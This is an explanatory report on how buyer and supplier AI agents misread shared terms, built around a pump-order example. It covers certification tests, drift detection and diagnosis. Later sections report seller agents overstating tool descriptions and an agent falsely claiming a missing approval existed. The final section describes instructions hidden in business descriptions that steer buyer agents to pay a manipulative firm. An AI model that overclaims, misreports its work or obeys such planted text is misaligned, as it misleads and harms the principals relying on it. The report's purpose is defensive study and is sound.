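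The four terms that failed certification were "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which are the ones a moderator acts on. They failed even though the average disagreement across all six terms was already below the 6 per cent threshold. An average can be low when a few terms have high disagreement, and certification also requires the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on a term's disagreement rate to be below the threshold. With 120 comparisons, a term can have at most two contradictions and still pass.

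The reduction is based on very few cases. If the researchers compared each term once per case, two terms and 50 cases make at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6 per cent is two or three contradictions. Chance could account for much of the difference. The test shows that the procedure can run on real language models, but researchers have yet to measure how large the benefit is.

Commercial moderation systems also differ widely. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave the same hateful sentences to seven widely used systems, whose average scores ranged from 0.51 for the most lenient to 0.94 for the strictest. The scores do not all measure the same thing, so they cannot show how often the systems contradict each other. The range also depended heavily on the sentences chosen. It was 0.42 to 0.94 for hate speech about "woke people", but only 0.81 to 1.0 for sentences with one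 severe racial slur. A certification test made of flagrant cases would therefore have found much more agreement than one made of disputed cases.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The bound applies to one term at a time, and errors add up across an order just as they do with matched terms. If each of four terms has a contradiction rate of 5 per cent, up to 20 per cent of orders could go wrong. To keep the total at 5 per cent in every case, each term needs a threshold of 1.25 per cent, which takes 239 comparisons per term without a contradiction. Schoenegger and colleagues mention a related problem with compound terms. Two agents may agree on "high" and on "risk" and still disagree on "high-risk". For a standard transaction it is easier to test the whole decision by having both agents read 59 complete orders and answer whether each may go ahead as written.

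A more serious limit is that the bound holds only for events like those in the test. Suppose 2 per cent of the buyer's orders have a reserved budget but no signature, and the agents disagree only about these. A random sample of 59 orders has a 30 per cent chance of containing none of them, in which case "authorised" passes. The test's conclusion is still correct, because the true contradiction rate is below 5 per cent, but the supplier then starts work on every unsigned order it receives. If the buyer's managers fall behind with their signatures at the end of the year and 30 per cent of orders arrive unsigned, the contradiction rate rises to 30 per cent without any change in either agent.

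For this reason the test needs two sets of cases. The first is a random sample of ordinary orders, used to estimate the rate. The second is a handful of borderline cases, written by people who know both businesses to find the disagreements that would do the most damage. These borderline cases should be left out of the Wilson or exact formula because they are not a random sample, but a single contradiction among them is enough to exclude a term.

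The formulas also apply only to independent comparisons, and Bowyer and colleagues stress that related test questions are not independent. Suppose a developer produces 60 cases by changing the quantity and colour in ten original orders. If the agents' answers depend only on the original order, the developer has ten independent comparisons. The exact upper bound after ten comparisons without a contradiction is 26 per cent.

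The agents must answer honestly, and their answers must predict what they do. The evidence on prediction is fairly reassuring, provided agents give their answers in a fixed field. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the decisions that language-model agents stated with the actions they took. When a program tried to extract the decisions from free text, two models' statements and actions seemed to differ in 26 and 22 per cent of cases. When the models put the decision in an explicit tag, the figures fell to 0.7 and 1.8 per cent, so most of the apparent inconsistency came from the program misreading the text. However, these models stated each decision just before acting on it, whereas an agent may answer a certification question months before it handles an order. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) separates the principles a model states in general terms from the choices it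 makes in detailed situations, which may differ. It is therefore better to test agents by asking whether a particular order is authorised than by asking what "authorised" means.

A language model may also give different answers to the same question. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that evaluations based on a single run ranked models in the wrong order 29 per cent of the time. Taking the majority answer over several runs improved agents' accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, because their errors were systematic. When tasks on which the runs disagreed were set aside, accuracy on the rest was 6 to 14 points higher for three of the four models. In a certification test, each agent could answer every case three times. Each case would still count as one comparison, and as a contradiction if any answer from one agent opposed any answer from the other.

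Even perfect agreement between the agents does not show that either uses a term the way its own company does. If both run on the same model, both may take "authorised" to mean that a manager has signed, while the buyer's purchasing staff use it to mean that the budget has been reserved. Someone at each company has to check a sample of the agent's answers against what the staff would say.

### Re-testing after a change

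A certificate describes two agents as they were on the day of the test. Either company can later change its agent by editing the prompt or the warehouse manual, and the model's supplier can change the model without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine model providers it examined offered dated or versioned model names, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently stood for. One general name, `deepseek-chat`, covered ten releases in 19 months.

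A model's behaviour can change without any announcement. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked several models every two weeks to repeat encyclopaedia text on 421 topics. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse text related to Israel much more often, and in September GPT-5 started refusing text about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change in infrastructure, although ordinary variation between runs could explain a single case. A company that re-tests only when a version number changes would miss changes like these.

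Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure or a new evaluation: a marked change in what a model can do or refuses to do, a measurable drift in its answers to fixed prompts, and a change to any component around it, such as the system prompt, the documents it retrieves or its tools. These triggers also work for certification. For the pump order, the third is probably the most useful, because the meaning of "delivery date" comes from the warehouse manual, not the model.

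Each company can check its own agent before it troubles the other. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh set that reflects new conditions, and offers a simple measure of drift:

D = the probability that the old and new versions give different outcomes for the same case

A change is not necessarily a fault, since the new answer may be better, but it shows which cases somebody should read. The measure also limits how much harm an update can do to a certificate. A case can become a contradiction only if at least one agent has changed its answer, so, as shares of all cases,

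new contradiction rate ≤ old contradiction rate + D(buyer) + D(supplier)

If the old disagreement rate was at most 5 per cent and each agent has since changed 2 per cent of its answers on the permanent set, the new rate could be as high as 9 per cent, and the term needs another joint test. If neither agent has changed any answers, the results on the permanent set give no reason to repeat the joint test.

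Running the full set every day would be wasteful, so a cheaper check for changes in the model is useful between tests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, so that even a tiny change in the model alters how often it gives each one. To find such prompts, they send random inputs three times each at the setting with the least randomness and keep those that produce more than one answer. For most commercial services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Later checks compare the new mix of answers with the old one, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods with the same level of access. If a service also provides the probabilities of its words, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a single step of further training.

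These alarms detect changes in the model, not in the meaning of "authorised". Harmless changes will cause most alarms, and a rewritten warehouse manual will not cause one, even if it changes what the word means. Each company also has to monitor its own model, because outsiders cannot normally control the settings of another company's agent.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested re-certification in their simulation by changing the meaning of a term after it had passed the first test. The new test identified the term and removed it from the core. The agents then settled on a common interpretation, and the vocabulary recovered. This confirms the steps work together as designed. In a simulation, though, the experimenters know something has changed, and the agents have no business reason to resist the new meaning.

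### Whose meaning should win

Agents can recover a lost term by renegotiating its meaning. In the researchers' version, they adopt the meaning used by the agent whose usage is more entrenched. The researchers describe the mechanism as a sketch and the rule as a simple heuristic.

The rule is a poor one for the pump order, though it has some merit, since the party with the most records and habits built on a term would have the most work to do to change it. The supplier may have handled thousands of orders under its reading of "authorised", far more than the buyer has placed, but that doesn't entitle it to decide when the buyer has committed to pay. That depends on the law, the contract and the buyer's internal signing rules. Under the rule, the larger firm would win almost every such dispute, and a firm that expected a dispute would have a reason never to adapt.

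The side that gives up its own meaning of a term would also gain less than it appears. If the buyer's agent adopts the supplier's meaning, the buyer's purchasing staff and their software will still use the old one, so the mismatch will be between the agent and the rest of the buyer's company.

Giving up the disputed word is usually better. The agents can replace "authorised" with two fields, `budget_reserved` and `signed_by_manager`, and "delivery date" with `dispatch_date` and `arrival_date`. This keeps both distinctions, and neither company has to change how it talks. The agents also need to test the new terms on cases they did not discuss during the negotiation, because they can easily agree on examples they have just discussed.

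Entrenchment is a reasonable tie-breaker where nothing hangs on the answer, such as which of two codes stands for a blue casing.

### A test plan for the pump order

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest thresholds of about 0.02 to 0.05 for safety-critical uses and 0.10 to 0.20 for exploratory ones. The plan below uses a threshold of 0.05 for terms that commit money or labour, and it uses the exact bound throughout. It tests the agents with the prompts, documents and tools they will have when they run, and each question contains the disputed term.

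| Term | Question for each case | Borderline cases | Threshold | Random cases, no contradiction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| authorised | Is this order authorised? | Budget reserved but no signature; signature from a manager whose limit is 50,000 euros | 0.05 | 59 |
| delivery date | Did the supplier meet the delivery date? | Pumps left on the date and arrived four days later; half arrived on time | 0.05 | 59 |
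| price | Does the invoice match the agreed price? | Freight added; tax added | 0.05 | 59 |
| pump | Does this item fulfil an order for a pump? | Pump set sent; bare pump sent | 0.10 | 29 |

The borderline cases should come first because they are quick and will probably show whether the agents use a term in the same way. The first case for "authorised", the first for "delivery date" and both for "price" will each produce a contradiction, so the companies don't need to run the 59 random cases on those words. They can instead run them on the replacement fields, including a price field that states whether freight and tax are included. Once the individual terms have passed, the agents judge 59 complete orders.

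For differences that can be stated in a sentence, such as arrival versus dispatch, asking the right question would have taken less work than the full test. The full test is worth the effort for vague terms, such as "urgent", "defective" or "equivalent replacement", where each company could write a sensible definition and the two companies would still disagree on particular cases.

Both companies keep the cases and answers with the date and the versions of both agents, and agree on what reopens the test:

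| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version, or an alarm from the change detector | The company re-runs the permanent cases on its own agent; any changed answer on money, dates or authority leads to a joint test |
| Change to a prompt, manual, tool or signing rule | The same, plus new borderline cases for the rule that changed |
| Three months without a test | Joint test with the permanent cases and a fresh random sample |
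| New kind of order, such as leasing | New random sample, because the old one did not include such orders |
| Dispute over an invoice or a delivery | The agents stop using the term at once, and staff confirm it by hand until it passes again |

When a term fails the test, somebody has to find the reason for the contradiction and change a definition, a prompt or a field before testing the term again with new cases.

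## Finding misunderstandings in running systems

A failed certification test at least shows which term to examine. In a running system, an error can go unnoticed because each agent's log is correct by its own definitions. The error appears only when somebody combines the two companies' results. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in factories, where people notice a divergence only through its consequences because there is no shared record of what each party currently intends.

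### From message to loss

Suppose the buyer's agent sends the order for 200 pumps on 12 February. This is how the misunderstanding about the delivery date would develop:

| Date | Event | Buyer's record | Supplier's record | Check that could reveal the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | The buyer's agent sends the order | Delivery 5 March | Valid order, delivery 5 March | The supplier's agent restates the date in its own terms |
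| 12 February | The supplier's agent confirms | Date matches the order | Confirmation sent | The confirmation gives separate dispatch and arrival dates |
| 15 February | Both sides make bookings | Crew booked for 5 March | Lorry booked for 5 March | Somebody compares the lorry's expected arrival with the crew's booking |
| 5 March | The lorry leaves while the crew waits | Pumps missing | Delivered on time | The dispatch notice includes the expected arrival, too late to help |
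| 9 March | The pumps arrive | Four days late | Order closed without faults | Somebody compares the goods receipt with the dispatch record |

The journey takes about four days, so the lorry had to leave by 1 March. After that, the buyer could still have moved the crew, but the pumps could not have reached the site on time. Nobody sees a problem until 5 March. With the illustrative costs used earlier, the idle crew costs 4,000 euros, while changing the lorry's booking in February would have cost 50 euros.

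The buyer's agent did check the date in the confirmation against the one in the order, but two copies of the same ambiguous value always match. Some automatic checks have the same weakness. *Learning to Choose* (2026) places checkpoints between agents. Each checkpoint compares embeddings of neighbouring outputs and triggers a retry if they are too dissimilar. This can detect a request that changes on its way through a pipeline, but the pump order and its confirmation would have almost identical embeddings. Version tracking doesn't help either, because according to *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), it detects conflicting edits to a file but not incompatible assumptions about a shared data structure.

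The supplier will also count this order as on time in its performance figures, so when the buyer complains, the supplier's staff will find nothing in their records to support the complaint.

### The Gradient Institute's account

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute call the buyer and supplier's situation "semantic divergence" in their August 2026 report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The agents share field names, status flags, units or deadlines but have no common specification of what these mean.

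The researchers classify semantic divergence as a risk factor. It becomes a failure, which they call a miscommunication at a handoff, only when the receiving agent acts on its different reading. Two companies can use "delivery date" differently for years without harm if the buyer always orders weeks early, so they can monitor for such differences before an order depends on one.

The controls fall into three groups, according to who can apply them:

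| Who acts | Controls | Use in the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Each company | Structured messages, clear roles, asking instead of filling gaps, logging interpretations | The supplier logs that its agent read 5 March as the day of dispatch |
| The companies together, by agreement | Shared definitions, joint evaluation exercises, dispute clauses | The contract defines delivery and settles whose reading counts |
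| The operator of a shared platform | Enforced message schemas, a shared test environment | The platform rejects orders without an arrival date |

Interpretation logging is the most useful of these for finding a misunderstanding afterwards. An ordinary log shows that the supplier's agent received "2027-03-05". An interpretation log also shows that the agent inferred the lorry should leave that day. A model's explanation of its own reasoning may be wrong, so it is safer to have ordinary code add the resulting action to the log, such as the date on the lorry's booking.

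Reid and colleagues acknowledge that agents can still interpret a field differently when a schema is enforced. Their coffee order example is invented, and they do not estimate how often such failures happen.

### What the 2025 failure taxonomy counted

Writers on multi-agent failures often cite MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three categories that researchers at UC Berkeley published in 2025. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises a version based on more than 1,600 traces, or records of runs, from seven agent frameworks. The most frequent failures were repeating a step (15.7 per cent), acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2 per cent) and not recognising when to stop (12.4 per cent), all of which can happen even when agents understand words the same way.

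The figure most likely to be mistaken for a rate of misunderstanding is the share of "inter-agent misalignment", and it depends on the version. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 36.94 per cent, from an earlier analysis of just over 200 traces. The later share is 32.3 per cent, with this breakdown:

| Failure mode | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Acting against stated reasoning | 13.2% |
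| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.8% |

All but the top figure come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026). That paper presents them as its own data, but they are almost certainly MAST's, because together with Meiklejohn's 13.2 per cent they add up to exactly 32.3.

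The MAST category closest to the pump order is failing to ask for clarification, but it also covers requests that leave something out, so MAST gives no estimate of how often differing ontologies cause failures. In the frameworks MAST covers, one developer also controls each team of agents, whereas the buyer and supplier agents have separate developers.

### Information lost between agents

Several newer studies measure what happens to a message as agents pass it on. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a pipeline of three agents that turned a technical product report into an advertisement. An engineer agent interpreted the report. An advertising designer agent saw only that interpretation and drafted the ad, and a product manager agent saw only the draft and polished it.

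The researchers ran the pipeline three times for each of five products. GPT-5 compared each advertisement with the original report and scored the drift from 1, for full agreement, to 10, for fabrication. Average scores for the products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. A score of 4 to 6 means the advertisement left out an important limit, such as calling a product "beach-ready" when it was waterproof only in pools. A score of 7 or 8 means a severe inaccuracy.

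The researchers also classified 61 individual changes: 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations, 3 misrepresentations and 2 fabrications. Some of the exaggeration probably came from the task, since advertisements are supposed to sell. The study did not include a comparison in which one agent wrote the advertisement directly from the report, so it cannot show how much of the drift the handoffs caused.

Huang and colleagues define a misinterpretation as a difference between an agent's reading of a message and the "canonical" reading. This definition works for a product report because the report is the standard for the advertisement. But the buyer and supplier each have a legitimate reading of "delivery date", and neither is canonical until a contract or a court settles which one applies.

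*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) more directly compares how often a fixed restriction, such as a stop until somebody gives approval, survives different kinds of handoff, with 120 runs of each. The restriction survived every run when the next agent received it directly as part of the task's state. It survived in 65.8 per cent of runs when the handoff put a deadline or plan ahead of it, and in 23.3 per cent when the handoff left the unresolved approval to somebody later in the process.

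Expressions of doubt are lost just as easily. In *EAIR* (2026), a study of ten models in simulated office work, 137 of 146 first summaries dropped a manager's statement of uncertainty. Some form of drift appeared in 96 of the 150 episodes, and in 60 of those 96 it was caught before reaching the customer. In one episode, an agent recognised that an approval was missing but later sent a message claiming it existed. A reader could find the false claim from the final email alone, but needed the earlier handoffs to see how it had formed.

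The pump order could fail in the same way, even if both companies used a shared ontology and defined "authorised" identically. If "budget reserved, signature expected on Monday" becomes "authorised" in an internal summary, the supplier will start work too early.

### Agents that do not check

*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) tested pairs of agents on puzzles in which each agent lacked something the other had. In one task, an agent saw four abstract symbols and had to describe them to a partner that could select symbols but not see the target. In another, an agent with a map guided a partner that could move but not see the map. GPT-4o played both roles in 400 conversations, 100 for each of four tasks. The pairs succeeded in 60.5 per cent of the conversations, with success rates ranging from 34 per cent on the symbol task to 80 per cent on a task that involved finding differences between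 two scenes.

GPT-4o also reviewed the conversations and listed 1,621 errors, which the researchers grouped into six types by the similarity of their descriptions. These three were the most common:

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Failed conversations with it | Successful conversations with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 34.7% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| Using feedback | 21.2% | 78.5% | 21.5% |
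| Grounding | 17.4% | 62.7% | 42.1% |

Verification errors are failures to check progress or keep track of the shared state. In one example, a tool reported that two grids still differed, but both agents declared the grids identical and blamed the tool. These errors were more common in successful conversations, possibly because agents that checked more often had more chances to make them. But they were associated with failure once the researchers controlled for the task and the other types of error.

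Grounding errors are ambiguous, wordy or redundant messages that leave the partners without a shared understanding. They are the error type closest to a semantic mismatch, but a semantic mismatch can occur even when a message is precise. The phrase "some items near the towel" is vague, whereas the pump order's date is precise and has two meanings. The 17.4 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often agents define terms differently.

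Hernandez and Wilson then added instructions to both agents' prompts, such as to treat a first interpretation as a hypothesis and to confirm shared understanding before proceeding. Success rose to 70.5 per cent in 200 new conversations. The instructions covered all six types of error at once, so the experiment doesn't show which instructions helped. The gain was also not statistically significant in any single task. GPT-4o is now an old model, and it judged conversations between copies of itself.

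*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) used newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a setting much closer to the pump order. The study covered more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, including legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent had its own principal, private documents and tools. The researchers found no case in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to check another agent's factual claim.

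The protocol did not reconcile the agents' records either. In one security case, an agent named the right computer in its written account but entered a decoy in the field specifying which computer to isolate. In a successful run, an agent confirmed the terms before filing "so our two copies reconcile line by line". This is good practice, but it would not reveal the misunderstanding in the pump order, because both copies already contain 5 March.

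Shekkizhar and colleagues list five failures of grounding and consistency: asking the wrong agent for something, filing before a reply arrives, wrongly reporting that a file is missing, filing records that disagree, and losing track of who authorised an action. Differing definitions could cause records to disagree, but the researchers do not count such cases separately.

### When every agent is right

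Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, states exactly when an agent can be certain of choosing a valid action. Take everything the agent can see, and list all the situations, or "worlds", that would look the same to it. The agent can guarantee a valid action only if, for every such group of worlds, at least one action is valid in all of them:

⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all worlds x with Ω(x) = y, for every observation y

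Here Ω(x) is what the agent observes in world x, and C(x) is the set of actions that are valid there. Suppose the supplier's agent sees only "delivery date: 5 March":

```
World 1: the buyer means arrival     valid action: lorry leaves on 1 March
World 2: the buyer means dispatch    valid action: lorry leaves on 5 March
Valid in both worlds:                none
```

The agent's observation is the same in both worlds, so any fixed rule gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. Choosing at random guarantees only a 50% chance of success, and a better model cannot improve on this without more information. But if a buyer who meant dispatch would also accept the pumps four days early, shipping them on 1 March is acceptable in both worlds and the ambiguity does no harm. The supplier's agent needs to ask only when no action is acceptable under both readings.

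One question would settle the date, because the buyer's agent knows what its principal means. Heng treats such cases as failures of the protocol, since the agents have the necessary fact between them. If neither agent can see whether a manager has signed, they can't settle "authorised" by asking each other, and one of them has to query the signing system or ask a person.

Heng tested this limit with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which had to identify the current version of a setting from a log of 60 events. The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When Heng hid that event, it solved between 12 and 17, and more reasoning, a second agent as a checker and majority voting made no significant difference. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40. The tasks concern missing facts rather than differing definitions, but the remedy for both is to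 supply the missing information.

A team can also fail when every agent has the information it needs. In Heng's example, a design agent converts a beam's length from metres to millimetres. A fabrication agent then converts it to inches but divides by 25 instead of 25.4. When a cost agent converts it back to metres, a 1-metre beam has become 1.016 metres long. A set of reversible translations is consistent exactly when every loop returns the original value. Checking each handoff is enough when the connections between agents form a tree, as they do with one buyer and one supplier. If a haulier exchanges dates with both companies, the three connections form a loop, and somebody should check it as a whole.

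Heng examined alignments that matchers produced for seven real conference ontologies in OAEI campaigns from 2018 to 2024. In 23 of 45 networks, a chain of equivalences through other ontologies merged two distinct concepts of the same ontology, although no single alignment showed a conflict. A typical chain, from the 2025 campaign, made "Author" equivalent to "Author of paper". Such a merger is a warning sign but not always an error, because two names sometimes denote the same thing.

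GPT-6 Sol then curated alignments for 40 tasks that each contained such a conflict. An agent given the whole network removed all the conflicts. When separate calls to the model each handled one pair of ontologies, conflicts remained in 9 tasks. Only a check of the whole network, not checks of individual pairs, detected the conflicts in these nine tasks. Repairing them removed 47 correspondences, many unnecessarily, and reduced the average F-score from 0.796 to 0.774. Heng chose tasks with known conflicts, so 9 in 40 is not the rate to expect in ordinary use.

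Only these alignment results directly measure a conflict between ontologies, and they come from published files rather than live trade. The advertising pipeline, the weakened restrictions and the missing approvals are cases of lost information, while the verification errors and the untested claims are cases of weak checking. Some of MAST's clarification failures and PARLEY's grounding errors may involve differing meanings, but nobody has separated those from the rest. A company that finds a faulty order should therefore not assume that conflicting ontologies caused it.

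### How to diagnose a faulty order

The diagnosis depends on records that both companies made at the time. For each field that affects money, dates or authority, the supplier could store an entry like this one:

```json
{
  "message_id": "order-4471",
  "field": "delivery_date",
  "value_received": "2027-03-05",
  "interpreted_as": "day the goods leave the warehouse",
  "resulting_action": "lorry booked for 2027-03-05",
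  "definition_source": "warehouse manual, version 12",
  "alignment_version": "3",
  "agent_version": "2.4"
}
```

With such records, the companies can work through five steps:

1. Compare both readings. Each company writes down what its agent took the field to mean before it sees the other's answer. They need to exchange only the entries for the disputed field, so prices and customer data can stay private.
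2. Replay the message. The supplier gives the order to a copy of its agent with the same model, prompt, documents and tool results, but no access to real bookings. It does this several times, then adds a sentence defining the delivery date as the day of arrival. If the copy now books the lorry for 1 March, the missing definition explains the error. If it still books 5 March, the cause lies elsewhere.
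3. Restate the message in the receiver's terms, without the disputed word. For example, "the pumps leave our warehouse on 5 March and reach you around 9 March" shows the problem at once.
4. Reconcile the outcomes. Staff compare the lorry's departure, the signature at the buyer's gate and the crew's timesheet, preferably for several orders. A four-day gap in every order suggests a difference in definitions, while a single late arrival suggests traffic.
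5. Check the vocabulary versions. If the supplier has since rewritten its manual, a replay with the current edition may not reproduce the error.

Version records matter inside one company too. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a platform where nothing ensured that two agents used the same version of its definitions. Agents could also call the same place "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area", so a search of the logs for one name would miss entries that used the others.

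The results point to different repairs:

| Finding | Probable cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's reading is stable, but the two differ | Differing meanings | Write a definition or split the field in two |
| The sender knew of a condition that the receiver never got | Lost information | Send the condition in its own field, not in a summary |
| The readings agree, but the action conflicts with a current record | Weak checking | Read the record again just before acting |
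| One agent's reading changes between replays | An unclear field or an unreliable model | Narrow the field and require a question when in doubt |
| The readings agreed until one side changed a document | Drift | Update the alignment and test the term again |

Heng's results support rereading the record before acting. In a simulated telecoms service, an agent acted on an outdated figure in all ten episodes designed to test this, although each action passed the ordinary policy checks. The agent never acted on an outdated figure when the software recorded what it had read and checked before each action that the information was still current.

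Restating and reconciling can also catch misunderstandings before anything goes wrong. The supplier's agent can send the expected arrival with every confirmation, and the buyer's ordinary code can compare it with the crew's booking. That comparison would have shown a four-day gap for order 4471 on 15 February, two weeks before the lorry had to leave.

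## Protecting against agents that exploit differences in meaning

Comparing the lorry's expected arrival with the crew's booking works only if the supplier's agent reports the arrival time truthfully, and a supplier that gains from the misunderstanding has a reason to misreport it.

### Error and exploitation

A semantic mismatch is an error when neither side is aware of the other's reading. It is exploitation when one side expects the other to read a message differently and uses the difference to its own advantage. Both can have the same outcome, in which the lorry leaves on 5 March and the crew waits. Repeated gains don't prove exploitation, because a supplier that honestly uses "delivery date" for the day of dispatch gains four days on every order. Better evidence is what information the supplier's agent had when it made a claim, and whether it keeps making the claim after the buyer has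 explained how it understands the term.

Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, found a way to measure this in a market where agents sell data tools to other agents. Let K be the set of things a seller's description claims, E the set that the seller's own evidence supports, and D the set that the product really delivers:

```
unsupported claims = number of items in K but not in E   (measures honesty)
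overclaims         = number of items in K but not in D   (measures accuracy)
```

Suppose the supplier's stock sheet lists bare pumps and pump sets, and its agent advertises both, plus installation. Advertising installation is an unsupported claim. If the pump sets sold out last night and nobody has updated the sheet, advertising them is an honest overclaim.

An agent can exploit differences in meaning even if no one told it to be dishonest. Reid and colleagues point out that a company may have committed to fair dealing while its agent arrives at a deceptive strategy during the negotiation. A system prompt with no dishonest instructions therefore doesn't rule out deception by the agent.

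### Overstated descriptions

Suppliers can gain by overstating what they offer when buyers choose by the description and cannot check it before they commit. For example, a buyer's agent that needs 200 pumps by 5 March cannot verify a supplier's claim of "all industrial pumps, fast delivery" before ordering. The supplier can easily write this, and the buyer discovers the shortfall weeks later.

Small changes to a tool's description can strongly affect whether a model chooses it. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools that did the same thing and edited the description of one. They ran each of 258 tasks twice, reversing the order of the tools, because order alone had a strong effect. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80 per cent of cases and the second in 14 per cent. Adding one sentence that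 praised the tool and urged its use led GPT-4.1 to use the edited tool in 78 per cent of cases and the original in 10 per cent. Across ten models, most of them small, the figures for this kind of edit were 82 and 7 per cent. A claim that the tool was actively maintained also worked well on GPT-4.1, but claims about the number of users had much less effect.

The tools in that experiment were identical, so nobody lost anything. Tang and colleagues instead used real tools that differed in quality, ten for Amazon data and ten for Instagram data. They first ran every tool on every target, so they knew which tools could answer each of 360 questions per platform. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92 per cent of the questions, and four tools could answer none. Each tool then had a seller agent that saw a real sample of the tool's output and could rewrite the description 19 times. Its only instruction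 was to get the tool selected more often. The buyers, Claude Code and Codex, saw only the descriptions.

Under all five seller models, the descriptions came to claim more than the tools delivered. This is how often the buyers chose the most capable tool at the end:

| Model writing the descriptions | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| None (the vendors' original texts) | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
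| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

A good seller can lose most of its customers without much harm to the buyers. Under DeepSeek's model on Amazon, the buyers it lost chose other capable tools and still got their answers. In 11 of the 16 markets without Gemini sellers, buyers did better than with the original texts, because a longer list of a tool's real features helped them choose.

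The Gemini sellers went much further. About half of their claims did not appear in the output they had been shown, and they copied the wording of popular rivals until the descriptions looked alike. The buyers then mostly chose whichever tool came first in a shuffled list. The buyers' success rate fell from 89 to about 30 per cent on Amazon, where random choice would have given 28 per cent, and from 77 to 40 per cent on Instagram.

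These buyers had no memory, prices, vendor names or usage counts, so the result fairly represents a first purchase from an unfamiliar seller. A company that buys every month would notice a useless supplier sooner. In a shorter test, one sentence telling the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned kept the exaggeration mild. But the seller's company writes those instructions, and the buyer cannot require them.

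Tang and colleagues connect the result to the economic theory of cheap talk, which concerns claims that cost nothing and that nobody can check. Suppose 4 of 10 suppliers can deliver by 5 March and all 4 say so. If a share x of the other 6 also say so, the chance that a supplier making the claim can keep it is

4 / (4 + 6x)

The probability that a supplier's claim is true is 100 per cent when nobody exaggerates and 57 per cent when half of the suppliers that cannot truthfully make the claim make it anyway. When all of them do, it is 40 per cent, the same as for a supplier picked at random, so the claim no longer helps to tell suppliers apart.

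*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists signed Agent Cards as a defence against impersonation. A signature gives the buyer proof of who made the claims on a card, but a supplier can still sign exaggerated claims. A company whose name is confusingly similar to another supplier's can also validly sign its own card.

Testing what a seller can do checks its claim directly, but someone has to pay for the tests. Tang and colleagues needed 300 runs per platform before their market could open. A trial order of one pump might cost the buyer 600 euros in goods, freight and staff time, which is reasonable before an 80,000-euro order but more than the whole value of a 400-euro one. The trial also doesn't show that the supplier can ship 200 pumps, and a supplier that recognises a trial can take special care with it. Tang and colleagues propose an approach that costs each buyer less. A marketplace's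 operator can already observe its tools running, so it can publish what each tool returns next to what its seller claims. The operator of a pump marketplace could do the same with arrival dates if it recorded when orders arrive as well as the suppliers' dispatch notices.

### Instructions hidden in descriptions

A description should only give information, but a language model reads it in the same stream of text as its principal's instructions. If the supplier's card contains a passage addressed to the buyer's model, the model may follow it, for example by ignoring other suppliers. The agent then treats part of the card as an order, while the buyer's company expects the card to contain only information. The attack works only if the model fails to distinguish information from instructions and the agent has permission to do something harmful.

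Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. The researchers compared an honest business description with five manipulative ones: false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and hidden instructions in a weaker and a stronger version.

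The five manipulations had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the stronger hidden instruction had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the manipulative business. The small models also paid more to businesses with false awards and reviews, which contain no instructions. All these models are from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also wrote the manipulations in advance, so a seller that adapts its text to a particular buyer might do better.

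Such attempts also occur outside the laboratory. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, 60 of them duplicates from one account. The count doesn't show how many succeeded. For a time, anyone could alter existing posts on the platform, so text could change after an agent had checked it. A buyer can guard against this by storing a hash of each description it has reviewed and reviewing the text again when the hash changes.

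The main defence is to keep untrusted text away from the agent that acts. A model that cannot order or pay reads the supplier's card and fills in a short form with the item, price and arrival date. Ordinary code checks the form and passes only those values to the purchasing agent. If the first model follows an instruction hidden in the card, it still cannot place an order.

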